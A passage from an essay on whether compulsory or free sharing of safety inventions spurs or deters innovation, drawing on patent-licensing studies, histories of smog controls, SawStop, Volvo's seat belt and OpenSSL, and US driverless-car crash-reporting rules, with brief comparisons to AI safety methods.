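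Some of these patents may have had little value and been filed only to obstruct a competitor. German owners had to pay a renewal fee that rose every year, so Baten and colleagues also made a count limited to patents that owners had paid to renew for at least five years. That count showed a 17% increase. The published version, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017), reports a 30% increase among the firms whose inventions the Americans had licensed. The working paper's comparison of firms had shown a 91% increase, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

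This increase can be consistent with the prediction that inventors do less when others can use their work, because the German companies lost only their existing American patents. They kept their patents in Germany, and in the 1920s they were again taking out new ones in the United States. The order therefore gave them new competitors without taking away the reward for the next invention. Losing a lead gives a company a strong reason to look for another, provided that it can protect the next one. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition.

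Fields with licensed patents may also have been growing slightly faster even before 1918. But in many of these fields, such as dyes and explosives, German factories had too much capacity after the war. Excess capacity normally discourages invention, so the true effect of licensing could be larger than the estimate.

### Invalidated patents and research budgets

A court that strikes down a patent also lets everyone use the invention for free. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied rulings by the US appeals court for patent cases. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to strike down a patent, so which patents survive is partly random. Citations to a patent rose by about 50% after the court invalidated it, mainly because small firms began building on large firms' patents. Watzinger and colleagues note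 that people go to court over important patents, which may be why this figure is much higher than theirs.

Fabian Gaessler, Dietmar Harhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, found that follow-on innovation rose by about 16% after the European Patent Office revoked a patent that a competitor had challenged. The rise was largest for the least and the most valuable patents. For the least valuable, negotiating a licence probably cost more than the licence was worth. For the most valuable, the new inventions came mainly from the owner's own market, and Gaessler and colleagues conclude that owners had refused to license to competitors because they would have lost more in sales than they gained in royalties.

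This supports the idea that voluntary licensing fails when a method is mainly a way to win customers. It also means that the patents whose release most helps follow-on innovation can be the ones their owners lose most by giving up. But not every patent blocks later work. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study on human genes that found patents had no effect on later research.

Frederic Scherer, in *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), looked at research budgets instead of patents. He compared American companies under licensing orders with other companies in their industries and found no sign that those under orders spent a smaller share of their sales on research. If anything, they spent a larger share. But governments tend to aim these orders at companies with many valuable patents, which are likely to spend heavily on research anyway. Those companies might have spent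 still more without the orders.

Colleen Chien (2003) avoided part of this problem in *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation?* by comparing the same companies before and after six compulsory licences on medicines in the 1980s and 1990s. Their patenting and other inventive activity did not uniformly decline, and Chien found very little evidence of harm. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Chien also argued that a licence is more likely to discourage research if the company can predict it and if it covers an important market. A permanent duty to share safety methods would meet both conditions.

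### Invention after a radiation scare

None of these orders concerned safety, but Galasso has studied a case that did. In October 2009, news broke that a Los Angeles hospital had given more than 200 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during brain scans. Similar reports from other hospitals followed. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Hong Luo, 2021) uses patents and US Food and Drug Administration product clearances to compare radiation scanners with other medical devices before and after the scare. Scanner makers developed more technologies for reducing the dose and brought out more new products.

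Hospitals and patients had become worried about radiation, so a scanner that used less of it was easier to sell. The patent rules had not changed. A regulator who wants more safety research can therefore try to raise demand for safer products, for example by publishing accident rates so that buyers can compare them, as well as change ownership rules.

The same evidence is a reason for caution about mandatory free sharing. If the manufacturers were mainly competing for worried customers, rather than trying to rescue the whole industry's reputation, a requirement to share for free would have weakened this motive. Galasso and Luo could not measure by how much, because the manufacturers they studied did not have to share.

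### Existing patents and a permanent duty

An order that opens existing patents cannot discourage the research behind them, because the owner has already done it. It can reduce invention only by changing what companies expect to happen to their next discovery. Bell could charge for its later patents, and the German firms could protect theirs. The Xerox order covered future patents as well, but only for six years and for one company.

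Mamrak thinks the Xerox order probably had little effect on other companies' expectations, because American authorities had already issued more than 100 such orders since the 1940s. That may be right, but it points to a weakness in the method. If the risk of a licensing order discourages every large company, research falls at both the companies under orders and those used for comparison, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the harm.

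A permanent duty on a whole industry would make the effects harder to measure, because there would be no unaffected companies left for comparison. The orders studied so far made one company, or the firms of one enemy country, share patents without receiving any in return. Under a general duty, each company would also receive its competitors' methods, as American carmakers did when they agreed to share their smog-control patents. We cannot determine from the Bell, Xerox and German data whether this would encourage research, by giving every engineer more to build on, or discourage it, by letting each company wait for the others' results.

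A regulator could learn more by phasing in a duty to share safety methods. If the duty first applied to some kinds of method, chosen at random, economists could compare research budgets for those kinds with budgets for the rest. Companies might move engineers to the kinds they could still keep to themselves, but that would also be useful to know.

### Citations, safety and secret code

A citation records that one invention built on another, but not whether anybody used either of them or whether anyone was safer as a result. Patent examiners also add some citations, including to patents the inventor may never have read. Citations are loosely related to value. Baten and colleagues mention two studies in which more highly cited patents on CT scanners and hybrid corn tended to be more useful. But many important inventions were never patented.

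The larger problem for safety methods is that companies usually use them without filing a patent that cites them. Suppose ten carmakers install a free collision detector unchanged and file no new patents. A study like the one on Bell would find no effect, even if the detector saved hundreds of lives. Yet it would count a patent on a trivial variation of the detector as follow-on innovation, even if the company never built it. Citation studies therefore miss most of the benefit of spreading a safety method, so a small effect on citations is a poor argument against spreading it. Better measures would be injuries per mile for cars, or harmful answers per million conversations for AI.

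Opening a patent also gives other firms less than handing over code would, because the order lets them use the invention but doesn't give them the know-how. The German chemical company BASF left critical details of its ammonia process out of its patent, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it. Bell's decree did require the company to give American licensees technical information. Foreign companies could use the patents for free but got no such help, and Watzinger and colleagues found a smaller effect among them.

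The transistor shows more clearly what teaching adds. Bell began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, four years before the decree, and held symposia to explain the technology to other companies' engineers. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that the licences and the symposia were both important. When Bell later cut its royalties, the technology spread no faster. For a complicated safety method, a modest fee may therefore matter less than whether the developer's engineers have to explain how it works.

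A duty to hand over code, test data and explanations would probably spread a safety method further than any of these patent orders could. It would also harm the developer more, because competitors would no longer need years to catch up. The patent studies found that owners responded mildly to less demanding orders. This is weak evidence that owners would respond as mildly to a more demanding one, particularly in software, where a company that expects to have to share a discovery may be able to avoid writing it down.

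## Case histories of safety inventions

Histories of individual inventions can show whether a safety device reached the people it could protect, which patent counts do not measure. American carmakers exchanged smog-control technology with each other for free, the inventor of a saw brake offered licences for a fee, Volvo gave away a seat belt design, and a few programmers gave away the code that protects much of the internet's traffic.

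### Smog controls and the 1955 cross-licence

In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars, and the public began to press carmakers for a remedy. On 1 July 1955, the main American carmakers signed a royalty-free cross-licence for pollution controls. According to the federal court opinion *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), they also agreed to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. No company could publish its development work or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed. Each company paid for its own research and could use the others' results.

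The agreement did spread at least one device through the whole industry. Some unburned fuel leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, the housing below them, and used to escape from there into the air. General Motors developed a connection that feeds this fuel back into the engine. TIME reported that the device cost the buyer $5 to $10 and that every American carmaker had used it without paying royalties since the 1963 models.

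In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their association, accusing them of having agreed since 1953 to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing and installing pollution controls. Under such an agreement, no company could have sold a device, or even announced one, before the rest were ready, so none would have had a reason to be first. Drivers may therefore have had to wait longer than necessary for the controls.

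Fifteen states sued the following year and gave more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that in 1961 the carmakers agreed not to install the crankcase device outside California until the 1963 models, although some companies were willing to install it a year earlier. The carmakers then allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that California's pollution board had said it would make compulsory.

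The states also accused the carmakers of appraising outsiders' patents jointly and of agreeing that if one company obtained a licence, the others must get equally good terms. An outside inventor would then have faced something close to a single buyer, and so been in a much weaker position than the inventor in Arrow's analysis, who licenses to competing producers. According to TIME, two outside companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, had developed exhaust controls. The carmakers rejected both companies' controls and adopted two systems of their own. The Justice Department alleged that they adopted these systems only because outsiders had already shown that exhaust controls were possible.

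Carmakers had little to gain financially from cleaner exhaust, because almost all the benefit goes to people outside the car. In the terms of the earlier worked example, both *a*, a company's own saving, and *e*, the customers it wins from rivals, were close to zero, so free licences took away little commercial reward. Carmakers still had a reason to agree on a delay. California law made a type of device compulsory once the state had approved two examples of it, so a carmaker with a working device could impose a cost on the whole industry, itself included. If there was any harm, it came from the alleged agreement to wait, which removed the risk that a competitor would prove a stricter standard achievable. The data exchange could still have helped the companies keep to that agreement, because it showed each one how close the others were.

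The carmakers denied all of this. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government had encouraged. The carmakers settled in October 1969 without a trial or any admission. A lawyer for General Motors later told a court that the company had settled so that its experts could "get on with the job". The settlement, or consent decree, is an appendix to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California relaxed the decree in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

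| | 1955 agreement | 1969 decree | 1982 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents from before the decree | Free to members | Free to anyone who asks | Free to anyone who asks |
| Later patents | Free to members | No cross-licences that cover them | Cross-licences allowed, but the Justice Department must receive a copy |
| Unpublished applied research | Members exchange it | No exchange, for ten years at first | Lawful joint research allowed |
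| When to install a device | Members allegedly decided together | Each company decides alone | Each company decides alone |

Like the Bell decree of 1956, the 1969 decree made old patents free to use and let companies profit from new ones. Outsiders could also copy the carmakers' recent technical reports, but had to offer the carmakers a licence, at a reasonable royalty, on any resulting patent. The decree let carmakers go on sharing basic research into the causes of smog, testing methods, and test results from advanced prototypes. The World Economic Forum similarly proposed that driverless-car companies pool their test scenarios.

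The Justice Department and the carmakers agreed in August 1981 to relax the decree, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. Judge Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set the agreement aside because the department had not published an explanation or asked for comments, both of which the law required. A year later, the court approved a version that let the companies do research together again but still forbade them to agree on delays. That version expired after five years.

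No court established that the cross-licence had delayed anything. The states and cities that sued after 1969 wanted carmakers to install pollution controls on cars they had already sold, and by 1973 they had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to some delay, but still dismissed the claims because the purpose of competition law is to protect competition, not to reduce pollution. He wrote that the cross-licence itself was legal, but he called the companies' joint efforts "less than spectacular" and found that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends.

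Research seems to have picked up after the decree. Even the plaintiffs said in 1973 that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy". But 14 months after the decree, Congress passed the Clean Air Amendments of 1970. The carmakers themselves cited that law in General Motors' *Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1971), which all the defendants filed together. They argued that the courts did not need to order anything because Congress was already forcing emissions down to a minimal level by a fixed date.

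*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) also gives regulation the main credit. The law set limits that no existing technology could meet, and Johnson thinks carmakers would have been unlikely to tackle pollution without it. The later history of the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas chemically, fits this view. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation attributes carmakers' choice of an advanced type in the late 1970s partly to tighter limits, cheaper parts and the fact that some technically strong companies wanted to defend their American sales. Research on that converter began in the 1950s, so the cross-licence had not stopped all invention.

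The decree and the new law came so close together that it's impossible to say how much each contributed. Based on the evidence, I think the law contributed most, because it gave carmakers a reason to compete on pollution, which the decree only allowed them to do.

Competitors can share inventions for a fee. When the United States entered the First World War, two companies held patents that blocked everyone else from building aeroplanes, and one of them, Wright-Martin, was demanding about $1,000 per plane. The government pushed manufacturers into a patent pool. According to *Cross-Licensing And Antitrust Law* (Klein, 1997), each manufacturer paid $200 per plane, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to its rival Curtiss, until each of the two companies had received $2 million. Arbitrators decided which other patents deserved a royalty.

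Klein, who then ran competition cases at the Justice Department, thought that most cross-licences help competition. But members of the aircraft pool had to contribute all their future inventions in the field, however revolutionary, and Klein doubted that this would be wise in peacetime. He thought arbitrators might set the payments too low, and he called a duty to license future inventions for nothing, which the carmakers had accepted in 1955, "the most obvious threat to the innovation incentive".

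### SawStop's patented brake

Steve Gass, an American patent lawyer and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws in 1999. The saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade, and a finger changes the signal much more than dry wood does. When the saw detects that change, a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second, so the user typically gets a nick instead of losing a finger. The user then has to buy a new brake cartridge and often a new blade.

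Gass first tried to license the brake to existing saw manufacturers. In early 2002, Ryobi came close to accepting a royalty of 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 5% if most of the industry took a licence, but never completed the deal. The manufacturers' trade association has said that Gass wanted as much as 8%. On a saw with a wholesale price of $300, the royalty would be $9 at 3%, $15 at 5% and $24 at 8%.

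The royalty was probably not the main obstacle. A manufacturer would also have had to redesign the saw to survive the sudden stop and pay for the electronics and the brake, and buyers of cheap saws care a great deal about price. Manufacturers complained that wet wood could set off the brake. They also worried that once one company sold saws with the brake, people who lost fingers on other saws could argue in court that those saws were defective.

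SawStop later claimed that this worry had led to a conspiracy much like the one the carmakers had denied. In a 2014 lawsuit, it alleged that the manufacturers had agreed at a 2001 trade meeting that none would take a licence, but the manufacturers denied this. An appeals court let part of the case go ahead in 2015, but SawStop eventually lost because it had sued too late. Again, no court ruled on whether the companies had agreed to hold back a safety device.

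After the licensing talks failed, Gass and his partners started making saws themselves and sold their first in 2004. Woodworkers who could afford these saws paid for the invention as part of the price. The company did well with professional shops and schools. Two decades later, though, its cheapest model still cost about $900, while a basic saw without the brake cost less than $200, and most American table saws still had no such protection.

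Having to avoid SawStop's patents may have encouraged Bosch to find a different mechanism. Its saw detects skin but drops the blade below the table without ruining it, which is arguably an improvement. But SawStop sued Bosch in 2015, and in early 2017 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents, ruled against Bosch. Bosch stopped selling the saw in the United States. SawStop also sued Felder, an Austrian maker of workshop machinery with its own blade-dropping system.

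The brake might not have spread faster without patents. Gass could develop it and build a company around it because patents kept competitors from copying it. Without them, the same manufacturers would have had the same reasons to ignore it, and perhaps nobody would have sold it.

In 2003, Gass also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products in the United States, to make protection compulsory. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023. Under the revised version, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. The commission counted about 49,000 blade injuries a year that needed medical treatment, and expected the technology to prevent most of them or make them minor. It estimated the net benefit at between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year. These forecasts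 depend on what people do when cheap saws are no longer sold. The rule would not protect someone who keeps an old saw or switches to a hand-held circular saw.

The proposed rule did not mention SawStop's method, but manufacturers feared that they could not comply without a licence to SawStop's patents. If they were right, the rule would have greatly strengthened SawStop's bargaining position. Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of $40 on each saw, and its customers would pay $15 more for a brake than the brake's parts cost. Without the rule, the manufacturer would pay a royalty of up to $15 per saw. With the rule, it couldn't sell the saw at all without a licence, so it would pay up to $55.

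SawStop tried to remove this objection in February 2024 by promising to give one important patent to the public on the day a rule requiring the technology took effect. Opponents replied that the company would still hold more than 100 others. Many of those may have been irrelevant or close to expiry, but a competitor would have had to pay lawyers to find out, and SawStop had already shown it would sue. A promise not to enforce any patent against a saw that met the rule would have been worth much more to competitors. The commission withdrew the proposed rule in August 2025, so SawStop never had to give up the patent.

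### Volvo's three-point belt

Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejector seats, designed Volvo's three-point belt in 1958, and the company delivered the first car with one in August 1959. One strap crosses the chest and another the lap, and they meet low beside the hip, so the wearer can fasten both with one hand.

Volvo says that it made its seat belt patent available to every carmaker, which may have meant only that it decided not to charge or sue. The patent did not cover every three-point belt. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented one in 1955, with the buckle in the middle of the body. Volvo gave away a better design that it had paid to develop, and other carmakers paid only to adapt it to their own cars and make it.

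Even so, the belt spread slowly. American rules required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, but carmakers could use separate lap and shoulder straps until the 1974 models, 15 years after Volvo's first three-point belt. If the design was free, patents can't explain the delay. Many carmakers believed that customers didn't want belts and that advertising them would make driving seem dangerous.

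Installing seat belts in cars did not make people wear them. In 1970, the Australian state of Victoria became one of the first places to require people to wear belts. No US state had such a law until New York's took effect at the end of 1984, and surveys in the early 1980s found that only about one in seven US drivers wore a belt. By 1990, when most states had laws, about half did. In Great Britain, front-seat use rose from about 40% to more than 90% when it became compulsory in 1983. This is good evidence that the law caused the increase, because the cars and belts were the same as the month before.

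Volvo says Bohlin's seat belt has saved more than a million lives. That is believable as a rough figure for all seat belts worldwide. In a 2015 report for the US road-safety regulator, Charles Kahane estimated that belts saved about 330,000 lives in the United States alone between 1960 and 2012. But his estimate covers all belts, including the lap belts that came before Bohlin's design, and much of the saving came from laws that made people wear them.

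The free patent saved lives only to the extent that it led other carmakers to use a good belt earlier than they otherwise would have. Suppose a royalty would have delayed them by two years in the 1960s, and that their belts saved 500 people a year at the low rates of use at the time. The free release would then have saved 1,000 lives. That would still be a remarkable result of one company's decision to forgo some royalties, but it's a thousandth of the number in the advertisements. Nobody knows whether a royalty would have delayed other carmakers, or by how long.

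Volvo continued its safety research after giving away the belt. In 1967, Bohlin published a study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden, which helped persuade regulators abroad that belts worked. The company later set up a permanent team to investigate crashes and developed new protection against side impacts and whiplash. It had an unusual reason to continue because it sold cars on its reputation for safety, and the story of the free belt became part of that reputation. A company whose customers don't choose it for safety would benefit less from giving away a safety invention.

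### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Software needs someone to keep repairing it, whereas a seat belt design needs little further work from its inventor once other companies have it. OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014, a large share of the world's secure websites and many phones and other devices depended on it, but almost none of their owners paid for it.

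In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that they had found independently. It was in a feature that lets two computers check that they are still connected. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive other data from the computer's memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that proved the website's identity. A volunteer had contributed the feature, one of OpenSSL's main developers had reviewed it, and the flaw had been in released versions for two years.

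OpenSSL had very little money. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised funds for it, wrote that week that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation also sold consulting work, but it had always earned less than $1 million a year, and customers mostly paid for features they wanted, not for a general review of the code. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

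This is large-scale free riding by companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the code was open, each could assume that someone else had already reviewed it.

The repair for Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption software, was a few lines long, and the OpenSSL project released it for free on the day it announced the bug. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that between 24% and 55% of the most popular secure websites had been vulnerable. Most of these sites installed the repair quickly. But a site that might have leaked its secret key also needed a new security certificate, which meant more work and sometimes a fee. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month, which suggests that people may skip the parts of a safety method that take effort, even when the method is free.

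Within weeks, about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, each promised $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund for neglected open-source projects, managed by the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), James Walden found that OpenSSL's developers simplified the code and adopted better practices. The number of reported flaws was a poor measure of this improvement because many more people were now looking for them.

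Free release also allowed others to develop their own versions of the code. Within days, programmers from the OpenBSD project copied it and began to remove the parts they thought nobody needed, creating LibreSSL. Google made its own version, BoringSSL. This useful follow-on innovation gave the internet some protection against a flaw in any one library, but it also divided the available engineers among three projects.

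Free release and lack of money don't fully explain Heartbleed, because well-funded companies that keep their code secret make the same kind of mistake, and outsiders have more trouble finding it. But the timing of the donations fits the idea of a shared accident cost. The donors had benefited from OpenSSL for years without paying for its upkeep, and they started paying after a failure hurt them all at once.

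Companies have kept donating since then, often after another scare. In 2024, an attacker slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after spending two years gaining the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer. A Microsoft engineer found it by luck, because logging in to a computer took half a second too long. In a survey that year by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of open-source maintainers said they were unpaid.

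Two events in 2025 showed how little funding there still was. In June, Nick Wellnhofer, the volunteer who maintained libxml2, a library used by Apple, Google and Microsoft, announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug. Handling security reports was taking him several hours a week. In September, the organisations that run the main public collections of open-source code said in a joint letter that a few donors were paying for a service that companies used heavily and mostly for free.

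AI has since made flaws easier to find, which leaves more of them to repair. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws in one release, all found by the AI security company AISLE. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for open-source security. In April, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it promised another $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

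These sums are far larger than the $2,000 a year that OpenSSL once received, but small for what they have to cover. At $200,000 a year each, $16.5 million would employ about 80 engineers for one year, and companies rely on many thousands of open-source projects. Credits help a project find flaws and perhaps write the fixes, but a volunteer still has to decide whether to accept each change. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance directly, which is closer to the state funding that Arrow had in mind.

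### What a single case can show

A single case can disprove a general rule, but it can't show how often exceptions occur. Volvo's later research shows that a company can keep developing safety inventions after giving one away. SawStop's history shows that a good safety device may not find licensees even when the fee is modest. People tend to remember dramatic cases, and case histories leave out devices that were never developed because an employer expected to have to give them away.

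The terms of sharing are also never the only difference between cases. A seat belt is simple and cheap, unlike a saw brake. If Volvo had charged a royalty and SawStop had charged nothing, belts might still have reached nearly every car and brakes only a minority of saws.

There was little demand for either the belt or the brake. Other manufacturers could have had the belt for free and the brake for a few per cent of the price, but for years most of them wanted neither. A duty to share would have given them permission they weren't seeking. A rule that requires a level of safety, by contrast, gives every company a reason to want a method that meets it, and gives inventors a market. The Clean Air Act worked this way. As Johnson points out, it did not tell carmakers what to install, so each could develop a device or license someone else's, and they came up with a wide variety.

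A required level of performance can make one company's patent indispensable, as the saw manufacturers feared. A government can address this by also requiring the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms, and the Clean Air Act has a provision of this kind for pollution controls. The performance requirement creates demand for the invention, while the licensing requirement limits what the patent owner can charge. Neither requirement would have funded a search for flaws such as the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL.

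To require a level of performance, regulators also need a way to test for it. They could measure a car's pollution in grams per mile and a saw's cut in millimetres, and Johnson notes that the emissions rules specified the test procedure along with the limit. No equally trusted test exists for whether an AI model will behave honestly in situations its developers never tried. Until one does, regulators can require AI companies to share a promising method, or even to use it, but will have trouble requiring a given level of honesty.

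## Interviews and reporting rules in the driverless-car industry

Regulators don't yet have an agreed test for driverless cars. Recordings of crashes and near-crashes would help them write one and help companies avoid each other's mistakes, but the companies that own the recordings rarely share them. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with such data to find out why.

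### Twelve people who work with crash data

Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, because corporate secrecy made open recruitment difficult. They interviewed each person by video for 50 to 90 minutes in 2023. The twelve interviewees all came from different organisations. Six worked for carmakers or a parts supplier, and six for organisations that specialise in automated driving. Several taught cars to recognise objects, one studied how pedestrians behave, and one managed the labelling of recordings. Sandhaus and colleagues describe them all as company employees, but three had academic affiliations, including a professor.

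All the interviewees saw advantages in sharing data. One complained that many companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Most interviewees' companies already blurred the faces of passers-by, and Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that companies may be using privacy as an excuse for not sharing.

They found two more serious barriers. First, crash data are expensive to prepare and reveal how a company makes its cars safer, so sharing them causes disputes even inside a company. Second, the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gives their company an advantage. "The data is the new gold", one said, because the first company to develop a solution will be the first to sell it. In terms of the earlier worked example, they believed that *e*, the business a company wins by being safer than its rival, is large. If they are right, free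 sharing would discourage research.

### How crash data reveal a design

Each stage of preparing the data can reveal something to a rival:

1. Engineers tell the cars which events to record and send back, such as overtaking in a tunnel. Their choices show which situations they consider dangerous. One interviewee's team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist is likely to end up there after a serious collision.
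2. The cars send back recordings from their cameras and other sensors. A rival could work out from these how the company designed its sensors, including those on prototypes it has not announced.
3. Staff label what the recordings show. The labels, and the way the company stores them, give clues to how its engineers built the model that drives the car.
4. Engineers look at the recordings that the model got wrong, add similar examples to its training data and test it again. The resulting dataset shows where the model failed and how they tried to fix it.

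An AI laboratory's collection of prompts that defeat its safeguards would be revealing in much the same way.

The data can also show who was at fault. One interviewee said that many rare events involve drivers breaking the law. If the company shared those recordings, its customers might stop letting it collect them.

Much of the cost comes from finding the few seconds of a recording that show a critical incident. Raw recordings aren't labelled, so engineers have to decide what counts as a critical incident and then search for examples. The recordings come in many formats, and one interviewee said there was no easy way to look up the 20 situations in which a vehicle had performed worst. Another interviewee's company had brought its labelling in-house and employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to do it. Even at $50,000 a year each, they would cost $30 million to $35 million a year.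 Some interviewees said working out what the problem was could take longer than solving it. A rival that received the finished dataset would skip most of this work.

Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist and how they work, but not how common they are. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people they could reach, who may be more willing than most to discuss company practices and who gave only a Western view. Even if they had chosen people at random and all twelve had agreed, more than a fifth of the industry could still have disagreed.

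Most interviewees also worked with data rather than setting research budgets, so they can report that colleagues fear losing a lead, but not whether their company would spend less on safety if it had to share. Engineers may dismiss privacy as an excuse more readily than company lawyers would.

### What companies must report

US companies must already report many crashes to the government. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. A company must report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

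| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the next month | No report |
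| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| A near-crash without contact | No report | No report |

The table gives the strictest deadline that applies to each crash. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The 2025 version demands less than the one before it. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, report every crash of an automated system, however small, and file a monthly report even if nothing had happened. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, part of its 2026 request to continue the programme for three years, explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA now estimates that reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.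 Part of that 39% fall comes from better estimates and more practised staff, so it doesn't mean the agency receives 39% less information.

The reports leave out most of what a rival's engineers would want. The order does not require companies to submit sensor recordings, code or details of the eventual repair. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Because companies report crashes but not how far their fleets have driven, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Some of the older reports are unreliable, since NHTSA found that companies had confused automated driving systems with Level 2 assistance.

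The omission of near-crashes matters because some dangerous behaviour involves no contact. For example, a driverless car that blocks an ambulance has not had a crash under the order. NHTSA can still act on such incidents. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency did so in a July 2026 letter to developers, which set a deadline of the end of that month.

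Crash reports can lead to repairs without companies sharing anything with each other. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA began investigating the developer Avride in May 2026 after 16 reported crashes. Some of its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow down for stopped ones. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. As with the Cruise recall, competitors could read what the old software did wrong, but not what the sensors had detected or what the software had decided.

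A duty to report helps a regulator find dangerous cars. Requiring companies to hand over data would help rivals fix their own cars, but it would be a much greater burden on companies than reporting, because it would give away what they learned by finding and studying failures. A government could reasonably require reporting without requiring companies to share their data.

US regulators are now working on rules for how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing new safety requirements. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule for which NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess automated driving. The agency expects to eventually develop objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. A company that failed one would have a reason to buy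 data, although the tests themselves would not transfer any.

### Two ways to pay for shared data

In *Safety First*, Krompier (2017) argues that NHTSA should make companies share data and that the companies that collected the data should be paid for them. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Tesla used data from the crash to improve the software in all its cars but did not share the data with other carmakers. Under Krompier's plan, Tesla would have had to share the data and would have earned royalties on them.

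The duty would cover maps and raw data from crashes, human takeovers, and dangerous situations that the car handled well, but not the algorithms that companies build from these data. The interviews suggest that excluding algorithms protects companies less than Krompier expected, because a rival can learn a good deal about an algorithm from the data its engineers chose and labelled.

Krompier also argues that vehicle-safety law puts safety ahead of cost. NHTSA required backup cameras although they would cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million for each life saved, well above the government's usual figure of $9.6 million. But the research that companies will decide not to do is harder for a regulator to count in advance than the price of cameras.

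Krompier proposes the two payment schemes outlined at the start. To see who would pay whom, suppose companies A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 units of safety data.

The first scheme is a compulsory licence for companies that fall short of NHTSA's minimum amount of data. If the minimum is 40 units and the rate set by law is $1 million per unit, B needs 10 more units and C needs 30. If both buy from A, B pays $10 million, C pays $30 million and A receives $40 million.

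Company A can sell some of the same units of data to both B and C, so it may earn nothing from half of its data. It also sees none of C's data, even if C has the only recording of some unusual crash. Krompier would address this with a separate rule for cars already on the road. If a company discovered a dangerous gap in everyone's data, NHTSA would order it to share the new information, and the recipients would have to fix their cars and pay a royalty.

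C could avoid the $30 million bill by recording 30 units of driving on empty motorways. To prevent this, Krompier proposes that the minimum specify kinds of data as well as volume, and that better data be priced higher. NHTSA would then have to judge quality and decide how much data is enough. Krompier concedes that this may be impossible, since the companies themselves don't know how much is enough.

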